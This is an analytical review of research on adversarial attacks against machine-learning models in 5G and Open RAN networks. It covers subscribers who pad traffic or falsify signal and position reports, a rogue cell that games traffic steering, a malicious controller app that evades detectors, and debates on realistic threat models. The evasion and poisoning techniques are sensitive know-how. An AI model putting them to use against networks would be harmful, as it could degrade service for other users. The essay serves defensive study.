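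An attacker who is guessing can be hard to tell apart from a customer with odd habits or a faulty phone, because the data doesn't record intentions. The May Day crowd produced a false traffic jam without meaning to. Android Police (2020) relays a similar report from Iceland, where drivers who slow down or stop to enjoy the view seem to cause jams on the map. A model that fails for odd but innocent users needs fixing whether or not anyone attacks it.

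The best reply is that an attacker can choose a direction and coordinate many devices. Suppose each of 100 phones can shift the network's estimate of demand by one unit. If 100 unusual customers shift it up or down independently, their effects mostly cancel and the typical total is $\sqrt{100} = 10$ units. One attacker who uses all 100 phones to shift it the same way moves it by 100 units. An attacker can choose a sensible direction even without seeing the rest of the network. In the test on transmission power, for example, the attacker pretends to be further from the base station, expecting the network to assign the phone more power.

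Crowds can also coordinate by accident, as the May Day demonstrators did. But Weckert noticed the effect and then reproduced it where and when he wanted. An attacker can also look for another weakness after the operator fixes the first, which innocent customers have no reason to do.

For a single phone that pads its traffic at random, I think the objection mostly holds. <br>

The damage is the same whether or not the customer intends it. To show that the attacker's guessing adds to the damage, a test would have to compare the attacker's changes with changes of the same size caused by ordinary faults and unusual habits. Apruzzese and colleagues don't make that comparison.

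### Is it an old attacker under a new name?

Research on attackers who work without feedback predates the 2022 threat model. The 2009 study of backbone traffic by Rubinstein and colleagues included one who added junk at random, with no information about the traffic on the network. Biggio and Roli's framework can also describe an attacker who knows a few features and can't query the model. Apruzzese and colleagues use the same four headings of goal, knowledge, capability and strategy, so their attacker is a special case of that framework.

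They can reply that 5G researchers had overlooked this case. They list 17 earlier papers on attacks against machine learning in 5G networks, all of which assume a white-box or black-box attacker. Many of those attackers would need access to the operator's systems, so an operator could reasonably conclude that keeping intruders out was enough protection, even though an attacker could be a paying customer who is already connected to the network.

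Apruzzese and colleagues believe they were the first to separate the four feature sets clearly. Unlike the word "blind", the sets give an operator a way to check a model before anyone attacks it, by listing which of its features a customer's device can change, directly or as a side effect. If none of the features that matter to the model are on that list, a customer can't fool it by changing how a device behaves, however well they guess.

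## What have tests on mobile networks shown?

In simulations, an attacker who had only their own devices to guess from made five of six machine-learning models for 5G networks perform worse. Only one of the five tests measured the service users would receive, and none ran on a working network. Later tests used more realistic equipment and found clear effects on the network, but their attackers could see and change far more than a phone's owner can.

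### Five models and their attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues rebuilt six models from published designs and attacked each one with changes that a subscriber could make. The sixth, which relies mainly on settings that only the operator controls, made no mistakes under attack. The table describes the other five. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, and an LSTM is a neural network for sequences.

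| Model's task | Data | Type of model | Attacker's change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise connections | 5.5 million connection records from a university campus | Random forest, 99% accurate | Padded packets from six devices | Strong for three of the devices, slight for the other three |
| Predict signal quality from other measurements | 27,000 simulated reports | Random forest, 95% accurate | False signal strength, or extra traffic | Large for false signal strength, none for extra packets or extra bytes alone |
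| Predict signal quality from past reports | 2,400 reports from a major operator's 5G network | LSTM | One false report a minute | Errors in later predictions |
| Recognise how a radio signal encodes data | 120,000 simulated signals | Random forest, 82% accurate, and a deep network, 72% | Noise in 10% to 40% of the measurements | Both fail when the noise is strong |
| Share out transmission power | 335,000 simulated layouts of 20 devices | Deep network | One or two false positions | Other users in the cell lose 3% to 20% of their spectral efficiency |

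### Padded traffic

The first model separates active connections from background ones, such as automatic update checks. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed active connections and false alarms, was 0.81 out of a possible 1. This is a better guide than the model's 99% accuracy because more than 95% of the connections are background traffic. Labeling every connection as background would therefore be over 95% accurate without finding a single active one.

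Padding affected the attacker's six devices very differently, and the attacker could not know in advance which three would be useful. The misclassified connections were all the attacker's own. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that other customers could suffer too, because the network divides its capacity according to these predictions, but they didn't simulate that step.

The same padding can poison the model if the operator retrains it on recent traffic. To test this, the researchers replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the training records from the attacker's six devices with padded versions, retrained the model, and tested it on unaltered traffic from the whole network. The model's performance began to drop when they replaced at least half of those records. Across the four tests, the padded records made up only 1% to 5% of the training data.

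The paper says that the six devices are about 5% of the hosts on the campus network, but they would be only about 2% of the almost 300 hosts listed in its appendix. The 5% may instead be their share of the traffic, since the paper also attributes 95% of the data to other devices.

It also isn't clear how much of the damage came from the padding itself. Each padded record replaced an original one, so at the highest setting the model had lost 90% of its normal examples from these six devices. The paper doesn't report a run that deleted those records without adding padded ones, which would have separated the two effects.

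### False signal reports

A phone regularly sends the base station a number from 0 to 15, called the channel quality indicator, that rates its connection. The base station uses this number to decide how to transmit. Predicting it would reduce the reporting needed and help when conditions change faster than reports arrive.

One of the two prediction models uses 16 other measurements, including the strength of the signal the phone receives. An attacker can falsify this strength, for example by making the phone connect to a base station that isn't the best one available. Apruzzese and colleagues replaced it with a value picked at random from elsewhere in the dataset, and accuracy fell significantly. Raising only the number of packets or only the number of bytes had no effect, even when the increase was ten standard deviations. Raising both reduced accuracy, but smaller increases reduced it more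 than larger ones.

The researchers found this last result almost counterintuitive, but the way a random forest works may explain it. Each tree compares a feature with thresholds learned from the training data, so a huge value has the same effect as any other value above the highest threshold. It may not worsen the prediction more than a moderate increase would, so an attacker can't assume that more traffic always does more damage.

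The other model predicts each report from the previous 30 and updates itself whenever a new one arrives. It trained on the first ten minutes of a 20-minute recording, which had one report per second, and then ran on the last ten. The attacker sent a false value once a minute. Reporting zero, the lowest possible quality, caused much larger errors than reporting a value within 3 of the true one.

According to the paper, the false reports were about 1% of the data. In fact they were 10 of the 600 reports that the model received while in use, or 1.7%. (They were 0.8% of the full recording, which may be where the figure comes from.) Even 1.7% understates their reach, because each false report stays in the model's history for 30 predictions:

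$$\frac{10 \times 30}{600} = 50\%$$

Half of the predictions therefore used a history that contained a false report, and the effect on the model's updates could last longer. If the base station used only the latest report, a false one would affect it for just one second.

Apruzzese and colleagues measure the damage as cumulative error, which grew over the ten minutes. This growth doesn't show that the model was getting steadily worse, because cumulative error grows whenever a new false report adds some error, even if the model recovers fully in between.

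They also limited the attacker to one false report a minute because they would hardly call constant false reporting an adversarial example. That seems inconsistent with their view that real attackers don't care about keeping changes small. A phone that always reported zero would probably be treated as having a terrible connection, whether or not the network used a model. In both tests, the wrong predictions were about the attacker's own connection, and neither test measured whether anyone else's service got worse.

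### Random noise in a radio signal

The fourth model identifies a signal's modulation, the way a radio wave carries data, from 256 measurements taken at the base station. A subscriber can't edit these measurements but can transmit noise. Apruzzese and colleagues altered 25, 50 or 100 randomly chosen measurements at seven strengths and repeated each test 20 times. As a worst case, they also altered the 25 measurements that mattered most to the model, which an attacker who was guessing couldn't identify.

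The deep network lost more accuracy than the random forest, but strong random noise defeated both. The researchers compared this with published attacks on the same kind of deep network. A white-box attack by Usama, Ilahi and colleagues (2021), which could change the input freely, was highly effective. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) studied a more constrained attacker who had to transmit over the air. Their black-box version was much less successful, but it improved when the attacker could sense the victim's channel.

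The strongest random noise probably shows little about machine learning. If the attacker adds ten standard deviations to 100 of the 256 measurements, the average added power is

$$\frac{100}{256} \times 10^2 \approx 39$$

times the power of the signal itself. The researchers kept the altered values within an acceptable range, which may have reduced this figure, but noise of anything like that power amounts to ordinary jamming. A fairer comparison between guessing and calculating would give both attackers the same transmission power.

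### A correct answer to a false report

The power-allocation model serves 20 users, five at each of four base stations. The attacker falsely claims to be further away in order to receive more power.

Apruzzese and colleagues measured spectral efficiency, the amount of data that a given amount of radio spectrum carries. With one false position, the attacker gained about 3%, while the four other users in the cell lost between 3% and 20%. Efficiency in neighbouring cells changed slightly. When two attackers in different cells lied simultaneously, both gained at the expense of the other users in their cells. The average in a cell sometimes rose a little, but efficiency fell in the two cells without an attacker and in the network as a whole.

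The model responded correctly to the positions it received. Suppose a base station has 10 units of power and wants two phones to receive equally strong signals. Anna is close by and receives all the power sent to her, while Ben is further away and receives a quarter of his. The right split is 2 units for Anna and 8 for Ben, so that each receives 2. If Anna's phone falsely reports that it is as far away as Ben's, the right split for the reported positions is 5 and 5. Anna then receives 5 units and Ben receives 1.25, about 38% less than before.

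The network is vulnerable because it accepts the position that Anna's phone reports. Even a perfectly accurate model or a hand-written formula would give her the extra power. Making the model less sensitive to position would not solve the problem, because a user who really does move away needs more power.

For this reason, Apruzzese and colleagues say that the attack harms the network through adversarial examples that are unsuccessful against the model itself. By their formal definition, however, the attack succeeds, because the output changes while the true situation stays the same. The two descriptions differ in whether "correct" means correct for the reported positions or for the real ones. An engineer who tests the model only against the positions it receives would find no errors.

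The researchers were surprised that one false position could do about as much damage as a black-box attack by Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2021) on the same model. The attacker in the 2021 study controlled all 20 positions and lowered spectral efficiency by up to 20%, or up to 60% with full knowledge of the model. The results are only loosely comparable, because the earlier attacker moved users by just centimetres while the new one could claim to be anywhere in the cell, and the 20% loss in the new test applies only to the worst-affected user.

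### What the simulations leave out

Three of the five datasets are simulated and one comes from the campus network, so the only data from a working 5G network are 40 minutes of signal reports. The researchers left out two kinds of recordings from that network, one because the signal quality never changed and the other because it was so irregular that their model couldn't predict it well even without an attack.

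Apruzzese and colleagues tested one type of model per task, except for modulation recognition, and they don't claim that every deployed model is vulnerable. A real operator would train on its own data and might add checks that the published designs lack. They also interviewed several telecoms companies, which agreed that the attacks were feasible and worth taking seriously. The companies' expert opinion is useful, but it doesn't show how a particular network would respond.

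More fundamentally, four of the five tests measured only wrong predictions, not poor service. A network might correct a bad signal forecast at the next report, or the error might affect hundreds of users. The researchers leave the financial cost of broken service agreements to future work.

### A dishonest cell

Some of the missing equipment has since become available through the Open Radio Access Network, or O-RAN. O-RAN is a design for the radio part of a mobile network, and it lets an operator combine components from different companies. A central controller runs apps that manage the network, many of which use machine learning. Researchers can install open-source versions of the controller and attack the apps while they run.

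Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025), in *Rogue Cell*, studied a network whose cells belong to different companies. If each company earns money for the users it serves, one of them may want to attract more than its fair share. The attack targets traffic steering, which works in three steps:

1. Every 10 milliseconds, one app looks for phones with unusually poor service.
2. For each phone it finds, another app forecasts the quality that neighbouring cells would provide.
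3. A third app moves the phone if another cell looks better.

The dishonest cell trains its own copy of the forecasting model. Using only the copy's final output (poor, average, good or excellent), it searches for small changes to its performance reports that would raise the forecast. It then sends the altered reports to the real controller.

The researchers connected the open-source controller to a simulator with six cells and 50 moving phones. They ran the network with and without an attack from the same starting conditions. Cell 5 attacked alone in the first test, and cells 1 and 5 both attacked in the second. The table gives the average number of phones that each cell served.

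| Cell | No attack | Cell 5 attacks | No attack (second test) | Cells 1 and 5 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.14 | 8.81 | 8.97 | 13.83 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 4.27 | 3.73 |
| 3 | 14.01 | 14.31 | 6.82 | 5.55 |
| 4 | 4.59 | 3.83 | 11.04 | 8.45 |
| 5 | 4.27 | 10.61 | 4.56 | 11.21 |
| 6 | 14.34 | 8.21 | 14.34 | 7.23 |

Aizikovich and colleagues report that the attacker obtained a "248.5% greater" allocation of users, but according to the averages, cell 5 served 248.5% of its normal number of phones, which is an increase of 148.5%. Cell 6 lost almost as many phones as cell 5 gained. In the second test, the two attackers together served half of all the phones, compared with 27% without an attack.

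Cell 5 gained between six and seven phones in both tests, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. But without an attack, Cell 3 served an average of 14 phones in one run and 7 in the other, so the exact percentages depend on where the phones happened to start. The study counted phones but didn't measure how much worse their service became.

This attacker controls only its own cell's reports, but it knows which steering method the network uses and can build a copy of the model and test changes before sending them. It is also short-sighted in time, since it tries to raise the current forecast and doesn't plan a sequence of false reports.

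The study also proposes a detector, called MARRS, that looks for dishonest cells. For each cell, a neural network learns to compress normal reports into a short summary. A second network reconstructs the original reports from this summary and the average summary of the other cells. If the reconstruction is poor, the detector marks the reports as untrusted. Including the other cells helps because a report can look normal by itself but be inconsistent with the rest of the mobile network.

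In the test, MARRS caught every malicious report and was 99.2% accurate. Its F1 score was 0.978, compared with 0.69 to 0.88 for three simpler detectors. These scores aren't fully comparable, because the published figures imply that about 18% of the test cases were malicious for MARRS and two of the other detectors, but about half were malicious for the third. The false-alarm rate, which doesn't depend on this mix, works out to about 1% for MARRS and 15% to 25% for the others, so MARRS still looks clearly better.

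It is harder to tell how much the comparison with other cells contributes. The paper reports that a version of the detector without this comparison missed nothing and had 93.2% precision and 91.7% accuracy. A detector that misses nothing can't have an accuracy below its precision, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

Judging several consecutive reports together removed the false alarms but let some malicious reports through. Aizikovich and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to avoid it. MARRS averages the measurements of all the phones in a cell, so it might miss a single phone that reports false measurements.

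### A malicious app in the controller

In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) consider a different attacker, who runs an app on the controller itself. They assume the app can read the data other apps use, observe those apps' decisions, and alter the shared data. The O-RAN rules limit what each app may access and require apps to prove their identity, but the researchers argue that an attacker could get in through a compromised supplier or an app with more permissions than it needs.

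The first target detects interference from images of the radio signal. The malicious app observes the target's decisions on 3,000 images, trains several substitute models to imitate those decisions, and uses one of the models to compute the attack. It can tailor a perturbation to each image or prepare a single universal one to add to every image. The table shows the target's accuracy when the attacker used the substitute that worked best with universal perturbations.

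| Attack budget | Tailored perturbations | One universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.8% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 87.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 66.2% | 89.2% |
| 0.3 | 39.8% | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 22.1% | 37.3% |

The target only has to decide whether there is interference, so random guessing would be right half the time. The attacker needed a budget between 0.3 and 0.5 for the universal perturbation to push the target's accuracy below that level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, these are very large changes. Their size matters less here than in a photograph because nobody normally looks at the images, but an automatic check on the data might detect them.

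Tailored perturbations look much stronger in the table, but they took too long to compute. The controller has to act within a second, and computing a perturbation with this substitute took 4 seconds, so 87.5% of the images would have passed unaltered. With a smaller substitute, it took 1.4 seconds, and 64.5% would still have passed unaltered. Tekgul and colleagues raised the same problem with attacks on game-playing agents. The universal perturbation avoids this delay because the attacker computes it in advance.

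Gajjar and colleagues tested both approaches on a small network with real radio equipment, one phone and a jammer. Normally, the app detects the jammer and tells the base station to adapt its transmissions. Under the universal attack, the app missed the interference and the base station kept a fixed setting, which led to more transmission errors and lower speeds. The tailored attack was less consistent because the app sometimes received unaltered images and responded correctly.

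The researchers also retrained the app to resist attacks, using two standard methods. Both forced the attacker to make larger changes, but neither stopped the attack.

Their second target switches off small cells when demand is low to save power. It decides based on how busy the cells are, and the researchers trained it on 40 days of data from a real city's network. Here the attacker wanted a particular wrong decision. At a budget of 0.5, the best substitute produced that decision 69% of the time and a wrong decision of any kind 90% of the time. At 0.05, it produced the intended decision about 1% of the time.

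This app makes decisions every few minutes or hours, so an attacker has time to tailor perturbations to a few cells. But tailoring them for 500 decisions took almost half an hour, so universal perturbations are more practical for attacking a large network. In an emulated network with three large cells and six small ones, the attacker switched off two of the small cells at a busy time. Their users moved to the large cell that covered the same area, and download speeds dropped suddenly.

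These tests show wrong decisions leading to worse service, which most of the 2022 simulations do not. But the attacker in these tests reads the model's inputs and outputs and writes to its data, and a subscriber can do none of these things.

### Has anyone tested the guessing subscriber on a working testbed?

The closest test appeared shortly before the 2022 threat model. Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, attacked traffic steering in the O-RAN reference software. According to Aizikovich and colleagues, the attack used manipulated signals from user devices to cause wrong decisions about service quality. Aizikovich and colleagues describe the inputs as very similar to legitimate data but designed to mislead the model, which suggests that the attacker could calculate them instead of guessing.

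Two recent overviews include no later test of a guessing subscriber on a working testbed, although neither set out to find one. Aizikovich and colleagues compare eight earlier O-RAN studies, and in four of them the attacker uses ordinary devices. One of the four is by Habler and colleagues, and the other three concern devices that flood the network with traffic.

*A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (Villa, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of known threats and the experiments that address them. The database lists 26 threats to user devices but no experiments on them. This is only indirect evidence about attacks launched from phones, because the database sorts attacks by target, so an attack from a phone on a controller app would count as an attack on the controller. Villa, Guerra and colleagues suggest that O-RAN researchers have neglected phones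 because others had already studied them extensively in conventional networks.

Villa and colleagues also think that researchers have paid too much attention to adversarial examples and too little to the basic components of the network. Testing the guessing subscriber would address part of that concern, because the test would start with an ordinary device and follow the effects through the whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues were held back by a lack of equipment, but that is no longer a good reason to skip the test. The phone in Gajjar and colleagues' radio test runs open-source software, so researchers could change what it reports, leave the controller alone, and measure whether a second phone's connection slows.

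## When is a myopic attack a realistic concern?

An attacker who relies on guessing is a realistic concern when they can influence a model's inputs without breaking into the system, the model's mistakes harm the operator or benefit the attacker, and a better view of the system isn't worth the effort or money needed to get it. 5G networks mostly meet these conditions. An image classifier behind a public interface usually doesn't, because anyone can see its answers and use them to improve on a guess. The evidence suggests that most real attackers use simple methods, but much of it dates from 2022 and 2023, and AI agents may since have made better attacks easier. Attackers who use simple methods may also still be able to see whether an attack worked.

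### From three conditions to a test

Apruzzese and colleagues gave three reasons to expect guessing attacks in 5G: the operator uses machine learning, anyone with a subscription can connect, and detailed service agreements put a price on poor service. They argue that other networks lack at least one of these conditions. A company's internal network may use machine learning and, if outsourced, may have a strict service agreement, but strangers can't join it. A 4G network is open to subscribers, but its agreements are looser and it doesn't rely on machine learning.

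The argument was partly a forecast, because in 2022 most working 5G networks were still upgrades of 4G equipment. Operators had only begun to install the standalone version that Apruzzese and colleagues had in mind.

Service agreements matter because they turn an error into a loss, but errors can be costly without them. A spammer profits when a filter lets an email through, whatever the filter's owner has promised anyone. A more general test asks five questions:

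1. Can the attacker influence the model's inputs without breaking in?
2. Does the model's output control something valuable?
3. Does an error cost the operator or pay the attacker?
4. Would a better view of the system cost the attacker more than it is worth?
5. For poisoning, does the model retrain on data from users?

An output can be valuable without giving anyone a reason to attack it. Drivers rely on Google's traffic map, but Weckert made no money from drivers by faking a traffic jam, and Google faced no penalty for it. This may help explain why the best-known attack of this kind was an art project.

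The cost of a better view determines which attacker to expect. Suppose a successful attack is worth $G$ to the attacker. A guess costs $c_0$ and works with probability $q_0$, while an attack with better access costs $c_1$ and works with probability $q_1$. Guessing is the attacker's best choice when

$$q_0\,G > c_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (q_1 - q_0)\,G < c_1 - c_0$$

For example, suppose a guess costs €20 and works one time in ten, while breaking into the operator's systems costs €50,000 and raises the chance of success to nine in ten. With these invented numbers, guessing is the better choice when success is worth between €200 and about €62,500, and breaking in is better above that. The formula leaves out people who cause damage for its own sake, and it includes the risk of prison only if $c_1$ does.

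One-step attackers must also choose between acting now and spending training time on a plan. On the two simulated four-legged robots, a one-step attack did about 84% as much damage as a planned one, so a plan might not have been worth the training time. But one-step attackers usually need to know the victim's model, so they are a realistic concern mainly when the model has leaked, when it runs on customers' own machines, or when a copy is good enough to stand in for it.

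### The test applied to three systems

| | 5G slicing | Network intrusion detector | Image classifier with a public interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs open to the attacker? | Yes, with a subscription | Yes, by sending traffic | Yes, by uploading images |
| Valuable output? | Priority and capacity | Security alerts | Depends on the use |
| Who gains or loses from an error? | The operator may owe penalties | An intruder escapes notice | Depends on the use |
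| Better view too expensive? | Usually | Usually | No, the interface shows the output |
| Retrains on user data? | Yes, in the 2022 design | Often | Sometimes |
| Attacker to expect | Guessing subscriber | Guessing intruder | Black-box attacker |

Slicing divides a 5G network's capacity among different kinds of service, such as video streaming and medical devices. It meets most of the criteria for a realistic concern, but the main doubt is the attacker's motive. A customer who harms the operator doesn't necessarily gain anything, and someone who only wants to disrupt the network could use a jammer. A customer who could make a background download look like active browsing would have a more ordinary motive, because the download would get priority. Retraining also gives attackers a way to poison the model, although a small amount of padded traffic had no visible effect in the 2022 simulation.

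A network intrusion detector watches traffic and warns staff about likely attacks. An attacker who has infected a computer inside a company benefits directly from a missed detection, because the stolen data can then leave unnoticed. But the attacker normally can't see the detector's output, because only the security team receives it. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, add that an intruder with enough control to see the output wouldn't need a sophisticated attack, since they could try changes until one worked.

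elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed attacks published from 2022 onwards and found three that an outsider might realistically carry out, each with a drawback. One adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets, which can make malicious traffic easier to detect instead of harder. Another infers what the detector is doing from side effects such as response times, but these also depend on how busy the network is. The third trains a copy of the detector, and the published version assumes that the attacker has half of the original training data.

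An image classifier with a public interface is a good target for a black-box attacker, who typically needs fewer than 1,000 queries by NIST's estimate. An operator who planned only for attackers who guess would miss this threat. If the classifier instead worked behind the scenes, for example by sending suspicious uploads to a moderator who replied days later, the attacker would be close to guessing.

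*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that organisations generally either let people query a model and see its outputs or give no access at all. The guessing attacker matters when there is no access, provided their data still reaches the model by some other route.

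### Should tests assume the strongest attacker?

Some researchers hold that a defence must face the strongest possible attacker, because any limit on what an attacker can do is arbitrary and won't last. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) strongly supports this view. It tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and bypassed seven of them. Some had looked strong only because they made the usual gradient calculations fail, and new techniques got past them. The paper concludes that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

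An attacker's knowledge of a system can also increase suddenly. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) is sceptical of worst-case thinking, but it describes two cases where this happened. In one, a facial-recognition service publicly exposed its code and training data through a badly configured web service. In the other, outsiders reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance, found text that it associated with safe programs, and added that text to malware, which Cylance then classified as harmless.

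Critics reply that worst-case tests misstate the real risk. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says that the standard test counts a model as robust if it classifies enough altered examples correctly, and that it is unclear how this applies to real deployments. *SpacePhish* (2022), a study of attacks on phishing detectors, argues that real attackers try to evade a detector only if it is worthwhile, and that worst cases are the exception. According to Raff and colleagues, preparing for worst cases by training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

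"Worst-case" tests have arbitrary limits too. Most allow only changes within a small attack budget, so they leave out the large, obvious changes that an attacker who is guessing might try. A model could pass such a test and still fail when a phone sends ten times its usual traffic.

Much of the dispute is about which limits on the attacker are likely to last. A limit on the attacker's cleverness, such as the assumption that they will use a particular algorithm, disappears as soon as someone publishes a better one. Limits on what the attacker can see or change are more likely to last because they depend on how the system works, and the operator can check them. For example, a new attack algorithm doesn't give a 5G subscriber access to the operator's computers. Nor does it let an outsider attacking an intrusion detector directly set the size of the replies to their traffic, which the computer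 at the other end determines.

It therefore makes sense to assume that the attacker is clever and limited only by their access, as long as the operator also considers what would happen after a leak. For a subscriber who is guessing, this means testing the most harmful change a phone could make, even though the subscriber probably wouldn't find it. This worst-case test gives an upper limit on the damage, but it doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to find that change, which an operator also needs to know when deciding how much to spend.

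### Do real attackers guess?

At a research seminar in July 2022, several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence by searching a public database of AI incidents. They found no incidents that they could trace to adversarial examples. Giovanni Apruzzese also led the 5G study, so the two papers are not independent.

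The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. The researchers examined a sample by hand. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, they found tricks that people had known for decades and no sign that anyone had computed gradients.

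This is good evidence that crude methods can trouble a commercial detector. It is weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare, because the sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. An attack that made the detector confidently label a phishing page as safe would never have reached the experts. However, many calculated attacks stop just past the point where the model changes its answer, so some of those should have appeared in the sample. The researchers admit that they can't prove the claim in their title; real attackers may compute gradients without leaving recognisable traces.

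The phishing pages also show why fooling the model may not be enough, since an attacker gains nothing from a page that gets past the detector if every visitor closes it. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) collected hundreds of pages that had evaded a commercial detector, most of them poorly made. They showed a selection to 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing. Participants easily spotted some of the fakes, but the best ones deceived most people, including IT experts.

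### Simple attackers can still have feedback

An attacker who doesn't compute gradients may still get feedback from the model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also analysed a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing, but they could see how the detector responded. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so using fewer queries may have taken longer, and a criminal may care more about time.

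*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the claim about gradients. It attacks a malware detector in commercial use by using gradients to find promising changes to a file, trying many of them and keeping the best. The paper points out that an attacker without gradients could try random changes instead and keep whichever worked best. A security team therefore can't dismiss an attack just because researchers used gradients to find it. The paper assumes that the random search would otherwise resemble its own method, but the two may not be equally efficient. Random search also requires the attacker to know which change worked best, so a 5G subscriber who can't see the model's output couldn't use it.

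Facebook's spam detector is closer to the subscriber's situation. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* describes it as four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The early layers block attacks at scale, including repeated queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system's response is delayed and combines several layers, so a spammer whose message disappears may not know which layer caught it or whether machine learning was involved.

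Research papers rarely model this kind of system. The same study reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against such attacks. Only three of those 88 gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time.

The survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests that researchers often overestimate what attackers can do, but it doesn't support dismissing the threat. Its 43 questions covered who can reach a company's training data, models and outputs, and Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with what six common attacks require. All six were possible at some of the organisations. However, many published attacks require the attacker to alter a larger share of the training data, or send more queries, than companies usually allow. Other attacks need little of either, so the survey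 team still recommends defences.

The researchers recruited volunteers through personal contacts and online communities, so the results may not represent industry as a whole. The survey also measured the access that companies give, not how often anyone abuses it.

### How quickly does an attacker's knowledge go out of date?

Even an attacker who once knew the model may be left almost guessing if the owner keeps retraining it. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this with three intrusion detectors trained on a public dataset of network traffic. On the first day, the attacker knew each detector completely and used three gradient methods to compute the best changes to the traffic. They then retrained the detectors daily on a mixture of old and new traffic, without any adversarial examples, and repeated the attacks using the attacker's outdated knowledge.

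The table shows the share of malicious traffic that each detector caught under one of the methods, projected gradient descent.

| Detector | No attack | Same-day knowledge | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 100% | 50% | 90% | 86% |
| Convolutional neural network | 100% | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

elShehaby and Matrawy emphasise that overall accuracy recovered to above 90% in every case. That figure is less informative, because they altered harmless traffic as well, which a real intruder would have no reason to do. On the measure that matters to an intruder, the simple neural network still missed 14% of malicious traffic after two days, compared with almost none before the attack. The support vector machine's complete recovery is also surprising, since it is a linear model and its new training data included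 old traffic. The paper doesn't explain why the outdated attack stopped working entirely.

The test gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage by letting them edit the detector's features directly. It also prevented them from updating what they knew about the model. Someone who had stolen the model once would have the same limitation, but an intruder with lasting access could steal the new version each day.

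Retraining probably doesn't weaken a blind attack, because a blind attacker has no knowledge that could go out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy expect this but didn't test it. They suggest that calculated changes may become little better than random noise against a constantly changing model. Comparing the outdated attacks with random changes of the same size would have shown how much better they were, if at all. Retraining also gives outsiders a chance to poison the detector if it retrains on traffic they can send.

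### Do the known cases justify the cost of a defence?

Few documented cases exist. Grosse et al., in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with new ones and counted 32 AI security incidents, many of which stemmed from poor security practice. Companies have little reason to publicise an attack and may never notice a successful one, so the true number could be much higher.

Raff and colleagues examined eight supposed real-world attacks, mostly from a public collection kept by the research organisation MITRE. They objected to many of them, either because the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal or because researchers had carried out the attack without intending harm. For example, someone who wears a hat with a strange printed pattern to avoid face recognition may attract attention. Raff and colleagues conclude that robust models help most after a data theft,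 or when customers receive a copy of the model and can reverse-engineer it.

The review excluded attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the 2016 attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned to write racist messages from Twitter users. This is reasonable for a review of algorithmic attacks, but it leaves out the attackers most like a subscriber who guesses. It also weakens the review's claim that poisoning is unrealistic for a typical company, because users poisoned Tay by talking to it.

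Raff and colleagues also ask when a robust model is worth its lower accuracy. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $r$ the cost of an error on an attack relative to an ordinary error. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model makes errors on attacks no more often than on other inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worthwhile if it gives up less accuracy than

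$$z = \frac{r\,p\,A}{1-p+r\,p}$$

(This follows from the equation Raff and colleagues start with. Their printed general formula omits a factor of $z$.) In their example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and all errors count equally. The robust model can then lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. They take this as a reason for most companies not to build a robust model.

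The answer changes greatly if a successful attack does more damage than an ordinary error. The robust model can give up 8.7 points when an attack does ten times as much damage, and 48 points when it does a hundred times as much. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the damage can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan abroad and the bank can't recover it.

The acceptable loss of accuracy is smaller when attackers guess, because many of their attacks fail anyway. If a guess fools the ordinary model with probability $q$, the limit becomes $qz$. If one guess in ten succeeds and a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit falls from 8.7 points to 0.87. An operator therefore needs estimates of how often people attack, how often they succeed and how much harm each success does. Nobody has published all three for 5G networks.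 For intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks for little benefit.

### Do AI agents make better attacks cheap?

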